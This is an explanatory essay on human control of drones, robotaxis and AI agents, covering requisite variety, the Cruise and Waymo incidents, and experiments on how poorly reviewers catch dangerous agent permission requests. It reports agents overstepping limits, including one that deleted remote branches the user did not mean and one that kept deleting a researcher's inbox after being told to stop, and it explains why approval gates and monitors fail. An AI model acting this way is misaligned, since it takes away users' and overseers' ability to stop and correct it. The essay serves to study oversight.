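Ashby shows why giving a device fewer options can make it harder for people to control. If a regulator R is perfect, whoever sets its target decides the outcome, whatever the disturbance D does. A farmer who tells a drone to stay above row 12 controls its position only if the drone can correct for the wind. If a designer removes those corrections, the farmer can still give the order, but the wind determines where the drone goes.

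The law also applies when the farmer is the regulator and the drone's outputs are the disturbances. The drone has 90 outputs per step, and a stop button gives the farmer two responses, pressing it or not. If the condition on columns held, at least 45 different outcomes would remain. Ashby reasons in the same way about dictators. By the law, Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though people commonly described it as total. Ashby left this claim to be tested in the future.

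A stop button can do much better than this calculation suggests, because pressing it breaks the condition on columns. Whatever the drone was about to do, it ends up hovering with its nozzle shut. One response can deal with any number of disturbances if it always leads to the same acceptable outcome. Every simple fallback output relies on this and becomes dangerous in situations where it leads to a different outcome.

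### Two objections to the law

In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) calls Ashby's concept a "limited tautology" rather than a general law. Dewhurst argues that treating it as an empirical truth ignores a wide class of phenomena that contradict it and may cause designers to miss ways of building effective controllers. Dewhurst does accept it as one strategy that suits certain situations.

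Ashby concedes part of this. He writes that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it is about how letters can be arranged in a table, and that it is trite in simple cases. For example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in brightness and distance obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

He also allows for protection that involves no response. A tortoise's shell withstands all sorts of blows and bites without doing anything, while a fencer without armour has to see each thrust coming and parry it. To cover shells, Ashby lets each outcome appear up to k times in a column, which changes the bound to

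V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an explanatory web page, calls this reduction "buffering". If the drone were heavy enough that each gust had the same effect as one other, k would be 2 and the minimum would fall to 6 − 1 − 3 = 2 bits, or four positions.

Dewhurst is therefore right to warn about missed options, since an engineer who thinks only about responses might add corrections when a heavier frame would be enough. The charge of tautology is weaker, because a statement that is true by arithmetic can still rule out a design. No advance in AI will let eight corrections hold a drone still against 64 gusts that all have different effects.

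The objection about scale is more serious, because Ashby's measure counts the drone's possible positions but does not measure how far off course they are. Suppose the drone's eight corrections were 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 centimetres. The law would still give a minimum of eight positions, and the drone could still achieve it, but those positions would be 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 56 centimetres off course. Both versions of the drone have the same variety and do equally well by Ashby's measure, yet the earlier version stays within 7 centimetres of its row, while this one can end up over the next row.

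*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) treats Ashby's condition as necessary but not sufficient, and develops a version in which a system needs enough variety at each scale. It also derives a trade-off between the scales. For example, ten small drones flying independently can inspect ten rows at once, but to lift a fallen branch together they have to give up moving independently. A system may not need to respond at the smallest scales. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) gives the example of raindrops, which a large surface can deflect without responding to each one.

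Even with these objections, the law sets a minimum number of responses. Engineers can use it to reject a design that has too few, but not to approve one just because it has enough, since the responses must also be of the right kind and size.

### The trade-off between variety and alignment

Chin and colleagues use the law to examine what happens when parts of an organisation or a machine have goals of their own. They call two goals aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other. The usual way to enforce alignment is to impose rules, but each rule removes one of the part's options and so lowers its effective variety. Designers therefore often cannot maximise both alignment and effective variety.

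Chin and colleagues' main example is a delivery company, which rarely wants to give its drivers unlimited discretion. A driver who is free to choose the route can get round a closed road, but is also freer to work against the company's interests. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that alignment sometimes requires more variety, since a part may need extra abilities before it can help. They also mention that in 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so when an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland could not use its own aircraft and had to call on the French and the Italians.

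The argument is conceptual, and Chin and colleagues do not measure how much variety a given rule costs. For a simple device, though, it is possible to count. Suppose the drone is working beside the stream, which lies to its north, and a rule forbids it to cross the boundary along the bank. A row of bean canes blocks the way east and south-east. A child runs up from the south-west. The drone has nine movements:

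- west, south-west and south take it towards the child;
- east and south-east take it into the canes;
- hovering leaves it where the child is heading;
- north, north-west and north-east take it over the water, away from the child, and the rule forbids all three.

A rule that protects fish has left the AI with no safe way to respond to a child. A runtime guard that enforced the rule perfectly would make this worse, because it would override the AI if the AI tried to escape across the stream.

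The designer limited the wrong output. The boundary was meant to keep pesticide out of the water, and a drone with its nozzle shut can cross a stream without poisoning anything. A rule that locks the nozzle over the water but leaves the drone free to move would protect both the fish and the child. If the boundary has to stay for some other reason, such as the neighbour's privacy, the designer could allow the drone to cross it when a person comes within three metres. The drone might cross needlessly if the camera misidentified a scarecrow as a person, but this would do little harm with the nozzle locked and the camera's storage off.

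### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, or robotaxi, owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to the *Consent Order*, Cruise's 2024 settlement with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the robotaxi braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

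The second movement was a fallback output. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software was designed to minimise risk and disruption after a collision. Often the car would pull over out of traffic, but sometimes it would stay where it was, depending on factors such as the location and severity of the impact. This time the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the car had not detected that anyone was underneath it.

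*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing of the crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour, stopped 1.78 seconds later, and set off again about a twentieth of a second after that. Remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. One of its cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The car stopped early the second time only because the software treated a slipping wheel as a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

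Engineers call the state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, this means only a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option.

The crash shows that a fallback can cause severe harm, but not that the car had too few options. The car could have stayed still, and Cruise reports that it would have done so with the updated software. The failure was in how the software interpreted the sensor data. It mistook a person under the car for a side impact, and its response, which would have suited a side impact, was terrible for the person.

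A tighter limit might have prevented the dragging. Koopman thinks a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, and should not move until it is clear where every pedestrian is, including anyone underneath. But staying still can also be harmful, because a car that never moved after a collision could block an ambulance or remain on a railway crossing. Stranded robotaxis had already blocked traffic in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have influenced the decision to make the cars move. A car therefore needs to be able to stay still or move, with a reliable way to determine which is safe and help from a person when it cannot.

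### Is human control safer?

Both sides can cite the crash. The human driver hit the pedestrian at 21.7 miles per hour, without braking first, and then left her there. But the investigators accepted that an alert human driver in the robotaxi's place would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman believes a safety supervisor in the car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the collision.

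Koopman also criticises the investigators for changing their standard of comparison. They accept that the car could speed up towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk because it predicted that she would be gone in time, but they excuse its slow reaction because a person could not have reacted fast enough either. Yet their own analysis found that the car would have avoided her if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

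Comparing the safety of driverless cars and human drivers requires crash rates per mile, not a single crash, and the most serious crashes are so rare that their rates are hard to establish. Cruise estimated that a fault in its software could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 copies of the software. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, such a collision would happen once every three and a half months to three years. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 100 million miles, the company would need about 300 million miles without such a collision. The same fleet would take more than eight years to drive that far, and the software would change many times during those years.

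Crash rates also depend on what counts as a crash and on who reports it. A simple count would have included one collision between the robotaxi and the pedestrian whether or not the car then dragged her. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. It paid a $1.5 million civil penalty for this and agreed to a $500,000 fine to resolve a criminal charge of providing a false record. It later added necessary details to four reports on other crashes, all at low speed and without severe injuries.

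Under the settlement, Cruise also had to report how many miles its cars drove in each postal area and whether a safety operator was available. Comparisons with human drivers need these details, because a car that drives mostly on quiet streets in good weather should crash less often than the average human driver. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a driverless car could be safer than average and still be more dangerous than a careful driver.

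A good overall record can also hide a bad response to one kind of emergency. According to Koopman, Cruise's chief executive cited the company's overall safety record to justify keeping the cars on the road after the crash.

The evidence that human control can be worse than automatic control is stronger for particular moments than for driving as a whole. The F-16's automatic recovery system, for example, takes over from an unconscious pilot for a few seconds, in a situation where its designers know which action is safe.

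### Is human control good in itself?

In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) asks whether people should want complete control over robots and AI even if they can have it. He thinks writers such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell tend to assume that more control is better. In the rest of life, whether control is good depends on what is being controlled, since self-control is usually a virtue but complete control over another person is slavery.

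Nyholm suggests that creating humanoid robots in order to control them completely might represent something bad in itself, because they resemble humans. But if an AI can count as part of its user, controlling it might be a form of self-control, and so a virtue. The "new control problem" is determining when complete control is unambiguously good.

According to a summary by Chin and colleagues, Vacek suggested in a 2023 reply that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. Considerable control is sometimes acceptable even over people, as when a parent holds a small child's wrist at the edge of a road.

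Nyholm's worry hardly applies to the drone, since nobody would take it for a person and steering it is much like using any other tool. It applies more to a companion robot that has a human face and obeys every order. Even there, the objection is to what total obedience expresses, which is no reason to think the robot would be safe without a stop button.

### Narrowing the task instead

Supporters of tight limits can fairly reply to Ashby that designers can reduce the disturbances instead of adding responses, since his law compares the variety of the two. The drone with corrections of 0 to 7 centimetres did badly in strong gusts. If the farmer flies it only on days when gusts push it by 7 centimetres or less, the drone has a suitable response to each of the eight disturbances and can hold its position exactly. Similarly, a photographer who takes only passport pictures, with a fixed lamp and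 stool, can manage with one camera setting.

The same reply applies to the child at the stream. If the farmer fences off the strip along the bank while the drone is working, no child can run into its path, so the boundary rule no longer blocks a needed escape. A simpler setting also makes the device easier to verify, because the model of its surroundings has fewer situations to cover. However, the farmer loses working days, and walkers may lose the use of a path while the fence is closed.

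This works best where the owner controls the place, as in a warehouse or a fenced field. A robotaxi company can choose which streets its cars use, but it cannot stop another driver from hitting someone there. When Cruise staff discussed tracking a pedestrian through such a collision, they used the terms "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical", even though the collision had happened. Chin and colleagues warn that designers may not foresee everything that can happen in an environment, and that the environment can change so much that a system no longer has enough responses.

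The wind can rise during a flight, even in a fenced field. A drone that can correct by only 7 centimetres will struggle to get home through gusts that push it 50 centimetres, so it needs more options for leaving its task than for doing it, such as stronger corrections and several clear places to land. The designer can keep these extra movements locked until conditions go outside the permitted range, and shut the nozzle whenever they are unlocked.

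## Can people exercise the control asked of them?

An approval gate prevents harm only if the request reaches a person in time, the person recognises that the output is wrong, and the person then refuses it. Suppose a farmer looks at 90% of the drone's requests before they expire, recognises half of the bad ones among them, and refuses 90% of those. The gate then stops

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 41%

of the bad outputs. Even a farmer who looked at every request and never gave in to pressure would stop only half of them. Supporters of human decision need all three fractions to be high, while critics think at least one of them usually isn't.

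### How many requests one person can handle

A reviewer who needs two minutes for each request can handle 30 an hour. If 60 arrive every hour, the reviewer must either spend only one minute on each or let the queue grow by 30 an hour. If the queue grows, 240 requests will be waiting after an eight-hour shift, which is another full shift's work.

Delays build up well before that point because requests tend to come in bunches. If they arrive at random and each takes s minutes to review, queueing theory gives the average wait before the reviewer starts on a request as

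wait = sρ / 2(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the requests take up. With two-minute reviews, the average wait is 1 minute when the reviewer is busy half the time, 4 minutes at 80%, 9 minutes at 90% and 19 minutes at 95%. An employer may think it efficient to keep reviewers 95% busy, but a ten-minute veto window would then often close before anyone had looked.

The drone makes 40 requests in a twenty-minute flight. A farmer who needs ten seconds for each spends a third of the flight answering them, which is tiring but possible. Answering three drones would take the whole flight, so the farmer could never catch up after a delay.

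*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies the law of requisite variety to people who supervise AI agents. It requires that human capacity, including any tools that extend it, match the agents' behaviour at its peak, so a team that copes easily on an average day can still fall short.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The robotaxi company Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

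The city's supervisors held a hearing in March 2026. In its account of the hearing, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The authority also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is hard to reconcile with Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator, in which the company counted only 829 cars operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The larger figure may count stops instead of cars.

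Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. That can be plenty if cars seldom request help. But if 829 cars requested help at once and each response took 30 seconds, 70 people would need about six minutes to respond to them all, even with no requests from other cities. After receiving help, a car could reach another dark signal at the next junction.

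Outsiders cannot tell how close to capacity the assistants normally are. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but that none disclosed how often their staff intervene.

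Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Companies generally program such cars to stop and ask for help when they are unsure, which is a nuisance when one car does it but can bring a district to a standstill when hundreds do. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean freeing particular cars first. That is difficult for remote staff who deal with each car separately.

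Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars more information about outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This leaves fewer decisions to people, which may well be safer, but only if the cars make the right decisions at the junctions where they used to request human input. Waymo also increased training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline and began to rank problems by urgency. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

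### Whether people notice errors

Even an unhurried reviewer can miss an obvious mistake. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. Another is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a message the more often they see it.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The experiments used older systems, but if the pattern still holds, adding a human decision will help less as devices improve.

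Newer evidence comes from software agents, many of which ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. To measure how carefully users review requests, someone has to plant some that a careful person would refuse.

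Anthropic had a research vendor test whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous permission request. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which another AI model judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

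| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column has the most worrying result for the approval gate, because people caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. Adding a second person might not help much. Two reviewers who each independently caught 13.6% of bad requests would together catch about 25%, so Article 14's two-person check would probably still miss most of them if its reviewers were no more attentive than these testers.

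The experiment may understate what people can do. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had no files of their own to lose. The decline over a session may also partly reflect which people reach 50 requests, if they are the ones who click fastest. And Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check its default. On the other hand, the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Even if the true catch rate were three times the measured 13.6%, most dangerous commands would still run.

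Reviewers also see only part of what an agent does. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Participants understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, and were less sure about the agents' decisions, use of data and other background activity. How closely they scrutinized agents varied with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the possible consequences.

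*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work on users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what the command would do, so reading it carefully would not have been enough. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

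### What experience does to reviewers

If attention fades within an hour, it may fade further over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The study put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths, using 11,429 reviews from 2025.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
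|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval may have risen because the agents' code improved, in which case approving more of it would be sensible. Yu and colleagues did not measure quality directly and cannot rule this out. But approval rose with a reviewer's own experience more than with the date, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Reviewers did not become more lenient in general, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Since comments became rarer, the code probably spent the extra hours in a queue.

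Experienced users may instead be changing their method of control. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of its coding agent let it approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of work steps that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from approving each step (an approval gate) to stepping in when something goes wrong (an override). An override is a reasonable way to supervise an agent whose mistakes people can reverse, but it comes too late to prevent damage such as the deletion of a customer database.

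### Drivers who supervise their cars

Many cars now steer, accelerate and brake by themselves while the driver remains legally responsible and must watch the road. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 24 drivers supervised such a car in a simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour and overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. In every automated trial it failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to correct it to avoid a crash.

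The researchers compared two ways for a driver and a car to share the steering. In "traded control", the car steered alone until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take over completely. In "haptic shared control", the driver and the car could apply force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver could correct the car continuously. Under shared control, drivers reacted faster, needed less force, and kept a larger time margin before a possible collision.

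After each trial, the drivers also rated how much control they felt they had. The researchers expected people who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings. George and colleagues suggest that people who react late have to make larger corrections, and may feel more in control because of it. Complacency is another possible explanation, but it fits badly with the finding that shared control appeared to produce both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control.

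The data confirmed only one of the 15 predicted links between the drivers' behaviour and their ratings. The more a driver and the car pulled against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. The car in fact followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver.

George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary because the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community. The experiment also made supervision easier in one respect than it is on a real road, because the researchers had warned drivers that the automation might fail, and it failed in every automated trial. A driver whose car has steered correctly for six months has much less reason to keep watching.

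The results are also a reason for caution about relying on what drivers report. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) analyses 99 of 103 interviews with people in the test programme for Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Such interviews can show what drivers want from a car and whether they trust it. But the interviewers recruited through social media, which may have attracted enthusiasts, and George and colleagues note that the questions in earlier interview studies were not specifically designed to measure meaningful human control. If drivers can feel in control and still react late, a manufacturer cannot use their satisfaction as proof that supervision works.

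### Nominal control and misplaced blame

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describe "nominal human control", a term from the UN talks on autonomous weapons for cases where an organisation includes people mainly to satisfy a policy and they have little or no real influence. These people may have too little time or understanding, or no way to change what the system does. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly warn that having a takeover button does not prove that control is effective.

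A person in this position can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers in a crash, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the organisation or the manufacturer. Suppose a farm worker has to approve 120 requests an hour from each of three drones, and one drone's spraying poisons the stream. The records show that the worker approved the spraying, but not that the employer had allowed only ten seconds for the decision.

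A human can make the final decision without having meaningful control, as a strike in the 2026 war on Iran illustrates. The strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, whose Maven software helped US forces to strike targets in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Whatever the cause, an officer's approval would not show that the officer had current information, knew of the warnings or had time to check the target.

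Boardman and McNeish, who work at a British defence laboratory, list six factors that determine how much control a person has, and treat each as a matter of degree. Most, such as time and understanding, resemble the conditions for a working approval gate, but the list also includes the ability to predict what the system will do. Like Manheim and Homewood, they accept that people sometimes cannot supervise a system during use, and that control must then come from limits set beforehand.

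### What improves supervision

The simplest remedy is to ask people for fewer, more important decisions. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of requests for individual permissions, but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts. Users may reject a plan because it is inelegant, so 39% is not the rate at which they catch errors. Still, it suggests that people read plans and are willing to refuse them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some products that ask the user to approve or reject a whole plan, and others that let an agent work freely in an isolated area and ask the user only when it needs to go outside that area.

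But a plan can be interpreted in more than one way. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are versions of code). The agent listed the branches on a remote server and issued a command to delete some of them, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Someone asked to approve the plan "clean up old branches" would have seen nothing wrong with it.

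Reducing the number of requests isn't enough alone. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

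The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. But the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that judged every action. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them because the participant approved them when asked.

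This shows that people can be reluctant to commit themselves in advance, and that a rule adds no protection if it only leads to another question. Supporters of control by design therefore have to get people to choose "never" for at least a few things. The finding does not refute the evidence of fatigue, since 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

The options in a permission request also affect what people grant. In a small trial, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gave 16 people a redesigned request that offered limited permissions, such as access to one folder. They granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with the usual design, whose "always allow" button gives an agent unrestricted use of a tool. Only three of the 16 had reported reading requests carefully, and 13 used "always allow" just to dismiss them. The redesign therefore helps even people who barely read the requests, because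 a hasty click gives the agent less access.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems show whether an action is reversible, and that they not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may be tired. They also want users to be able to reject an entire approach, not just a single action. Otherwise, an agent denied permission to delete a folder might ask to delete its files one at a time until the user gives in.

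More time helps only if people use it to examine what they are overseeing. The code reviewers took more than three times as long to respond but commented less. People reacted faster under shared steering, which suggests that continuous involvement may be a better use of their time than waiting for an alarm. A driver can stay involved in this way with one car, but the approach would not suit an assistant responsible for 43 cars.

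Employers can also test reviewers the way Anthropic's vendor did. If one request in 100 were a harmless fake, a reviewer handling 100 a day would face about 20 tests a month, and the employer could see attention falling before a real mistake got through. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, having a second person check long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects that appeared later. They did not test these measures, and Anthropic's experiment measured attention but did not test ways to improve it. Reviewers who expect planted cases might become more careful, or they might just refuse more requests of every kind.

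A refusal also has to take effect. Yan recounts that an agent began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting, and that it continued when she told it to stop. No mechanism separate from the model enforced her instruction. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops it. An employer can check whether refusals take effect by refusing a harmless request and seeing whether the action still happens. It is harder to check whether a worker feels free to refuse.

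Another approach is to have an automated check decide most requests and ask people only the questions it handles badly. On 52 real cases in which Anthropic's coding agent had overstepped its instructions, an earlier version of the company's check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A person who has stopped reading technical commands may still answer correctly when asked, "Did you mean to delete your colleagues' work too?" Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes infrastructure changes, but it has not published a test of how many errors those reviewers catch.

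## Does limiting outputs limit their effects?

If reviewers miss most of the bad requests they see, control depends more on limits set in advance. But these limits restrict what a device puts out, while the effects on fish or a neighbour depend on what happens afterwards, so a drone can follow all its rules and still poison a stream.

### Five routes to harm

Small outputs can add up. Suppose a rule allows 0.1 litres of pesticide to drift into the stream each week, a third of what the stream tolerates, but 80% of what is already there stays in the mud until the next week. After n weeks of spraying, the stream holds

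0.1 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / 0.2 litres.

That is just under 0.3 litres after four weeks and 0.34 after five. The drone has kept to its weekly limit throughout. Keeping the amount within 0.3 litres indefinitely would require a weekly limit of 0.06 litres.

Outputs that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. A company may let a software agent read its customer list and send emails to suppliers. Each permission is reasonable, but together they allow the agent to email the list to a supplier. An agent with 20 permitted actions has 190 pairs of actions and 1,140 groups of three, and few companies will review them all.

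A device can misread the situation a limit depends on. For example, a drone may be barred from spraying when the wind is above 4 metres per second. If the wind sensor is sheltered by a hedge, it may read 3 when the wind over the beans is 6, and the drone will spray when the limit should have stopped it.

People and other machines react to what a device does. A neighbour who hears that the drone avoids people may stop calling the children in before it flies. If a supplier's pricing software detects that a shopping agent approves anything under €200, the supplier may start charging €199.

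Finally, several devices can together do too much even if each stays within its own limits. The designer of any one device can hardly prevent this, because no device has malfunctioned.

### Two drones and one stream

The drone's budget of 15 litres near the bank came from a drift of 2% and a stream that tolerates 0.3 litres. Suppose a second farmer, upstream, buys the same drone with the same budget. If both use all of it, the stream receives

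2 × 15 × 0.02 = 0.6 litres,

twice what it tolerates. Both flight records show perfect compliance, and a proof that each drone respects its budget would be correct.

The simplest remedy is to give each drone a fixed share of 7.5 litres. The drones then don't need to communicate, but the shares may not match what each field needs. If one field needs 12 litres and the other 2, the total of 14 is within the budget, yet the first drone has to stop at 7.5. The shares also become too large if a third farmer buys a drone.

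A shared budget would instead keep one running total for the stream. It should count what reaches the water, because drones differ in how much of their spray drifts. If V₁ and V₂ are the volumes sprayed and d₁ and d₂ the fractions that drift, the rule is

d₁V₁ + d₂V₂ ≤ 0.3.

A drone that flies low and loses 1% could spray 12 litres while another that loses 4% sprays 4.5.

Each drone has to reserve its litres before it opens the nozzle, and the system has to process one reservation at a time. Suppose both drones lose 2% of their spray to the stream, and 12 of the 15 litres have been used. If the drones only check the total before spraying, and do so at the same moment, each finds 3 litres left and sprays them. That makes 18 litres and puts 0.36 litres in the stream. A drone can give back any part of its reservation it doesn't use. If it loses contact during the flight, the system must count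 the whole reservation as spent, and a drone that cannot make a reservation must keep its nozzle shut near the bank. The farmers would therefore lose some spraying time when the signal is weak.

Somebody also has to run the system, decide who gets the last few litres and make everyone upstream take part, including the farmer who sprays by hand. A manufacturer can't do this, since it has records only from its own drones. The water authority could, but it would need legal powers as well as software. If it entered the wrong tolerance for the stream, the error would affect every drone at once.

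### A trap that squirts poison at cats

Conservation work in Australia provides some field evidence on devices that act on nature. The Felixer is a solar-powered trap that squirts gel containing 8 milligrams of the poison 1080 onto passing feral cats and foxes, which lick it off their fur. Older models use laser rangefinders to recognise a cat by its size, shape and speed. Newer ones add a camera and an AI model.

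According to the Australian guide *Feral cat management tool*, only trained and authorised people may load poison into the trap. They must first run it in photo-only mode for at least two weeks, and may not arm it if it identifies more than 0.5% of off-target animals as targets. The trap holds 20 cartridges, but the regulator normally allows only 10 at a time. Pet owners can fit their animals with Bluetooth tags that deactivate the trap.

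In the longest trial, Pedler, Read and colleagues ran up to nine Felixers in the New South Wales desert over 30 months (*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, 2024). The traps fired at 292 of the 1,144 cats that passed. They also fired at nine kangaroos, a bilby (a small burrowing marsupial) and a tumbleweed, but at none of the 273 people or 2,389 vehicles. Pedler and colleagues put the traps' accuracy in sparing non-targets at 99.93%.

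That percentage is less informative than it looks, because it includes thousands of mice, vehicles and wind-blown debris that hardly resemble a cat. Results for single species vary far more. In *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022) tested the trap mainly in Tasmania, always in photo-only mode. The trap almost never misidentified quolls, which are cat-sized marsupial predators, but it identified Tasmanian devils, an endangered species, as targets on almost a quarter of their passes.

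| Animals passing the trap | Study | Passes | Identified as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-targets | Pedler and colleagues | about 16,280 | 0.07% |
| Kangaroos, cautious setting | Pedler and colleagues | 979 | 0.41% |
| Kangaroos, standard setting | Pedler and colleagues | 222 | 2.25% |
| Spotted-tailed quolls | Rickards and colleagues | 507 | 0.2% |
| Tasmanian devils | Rickards and colleagues | 528 | 23.1% |

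The guide is unclear about whether the 0.5% threshold applies to each species or to all animals together. If it applies to all animals together, a site with many mice could pass the test even if the trap misidentified every devil.

The table also shows that the older traps fired at fewer passing cats on the cautious setting (20–23%) than on the standard setting (40–43%). Better recognition seems to ease this trade-off between avoiding misfires and catching cats, since the AI model fired at 44% of cats and at nothing else. But it ran for only 601 trap-nights. The older models misfired 11 times in 4,723 trap-nights, and at that rate the AI model would have had about a one-in-four chance of no misfires.

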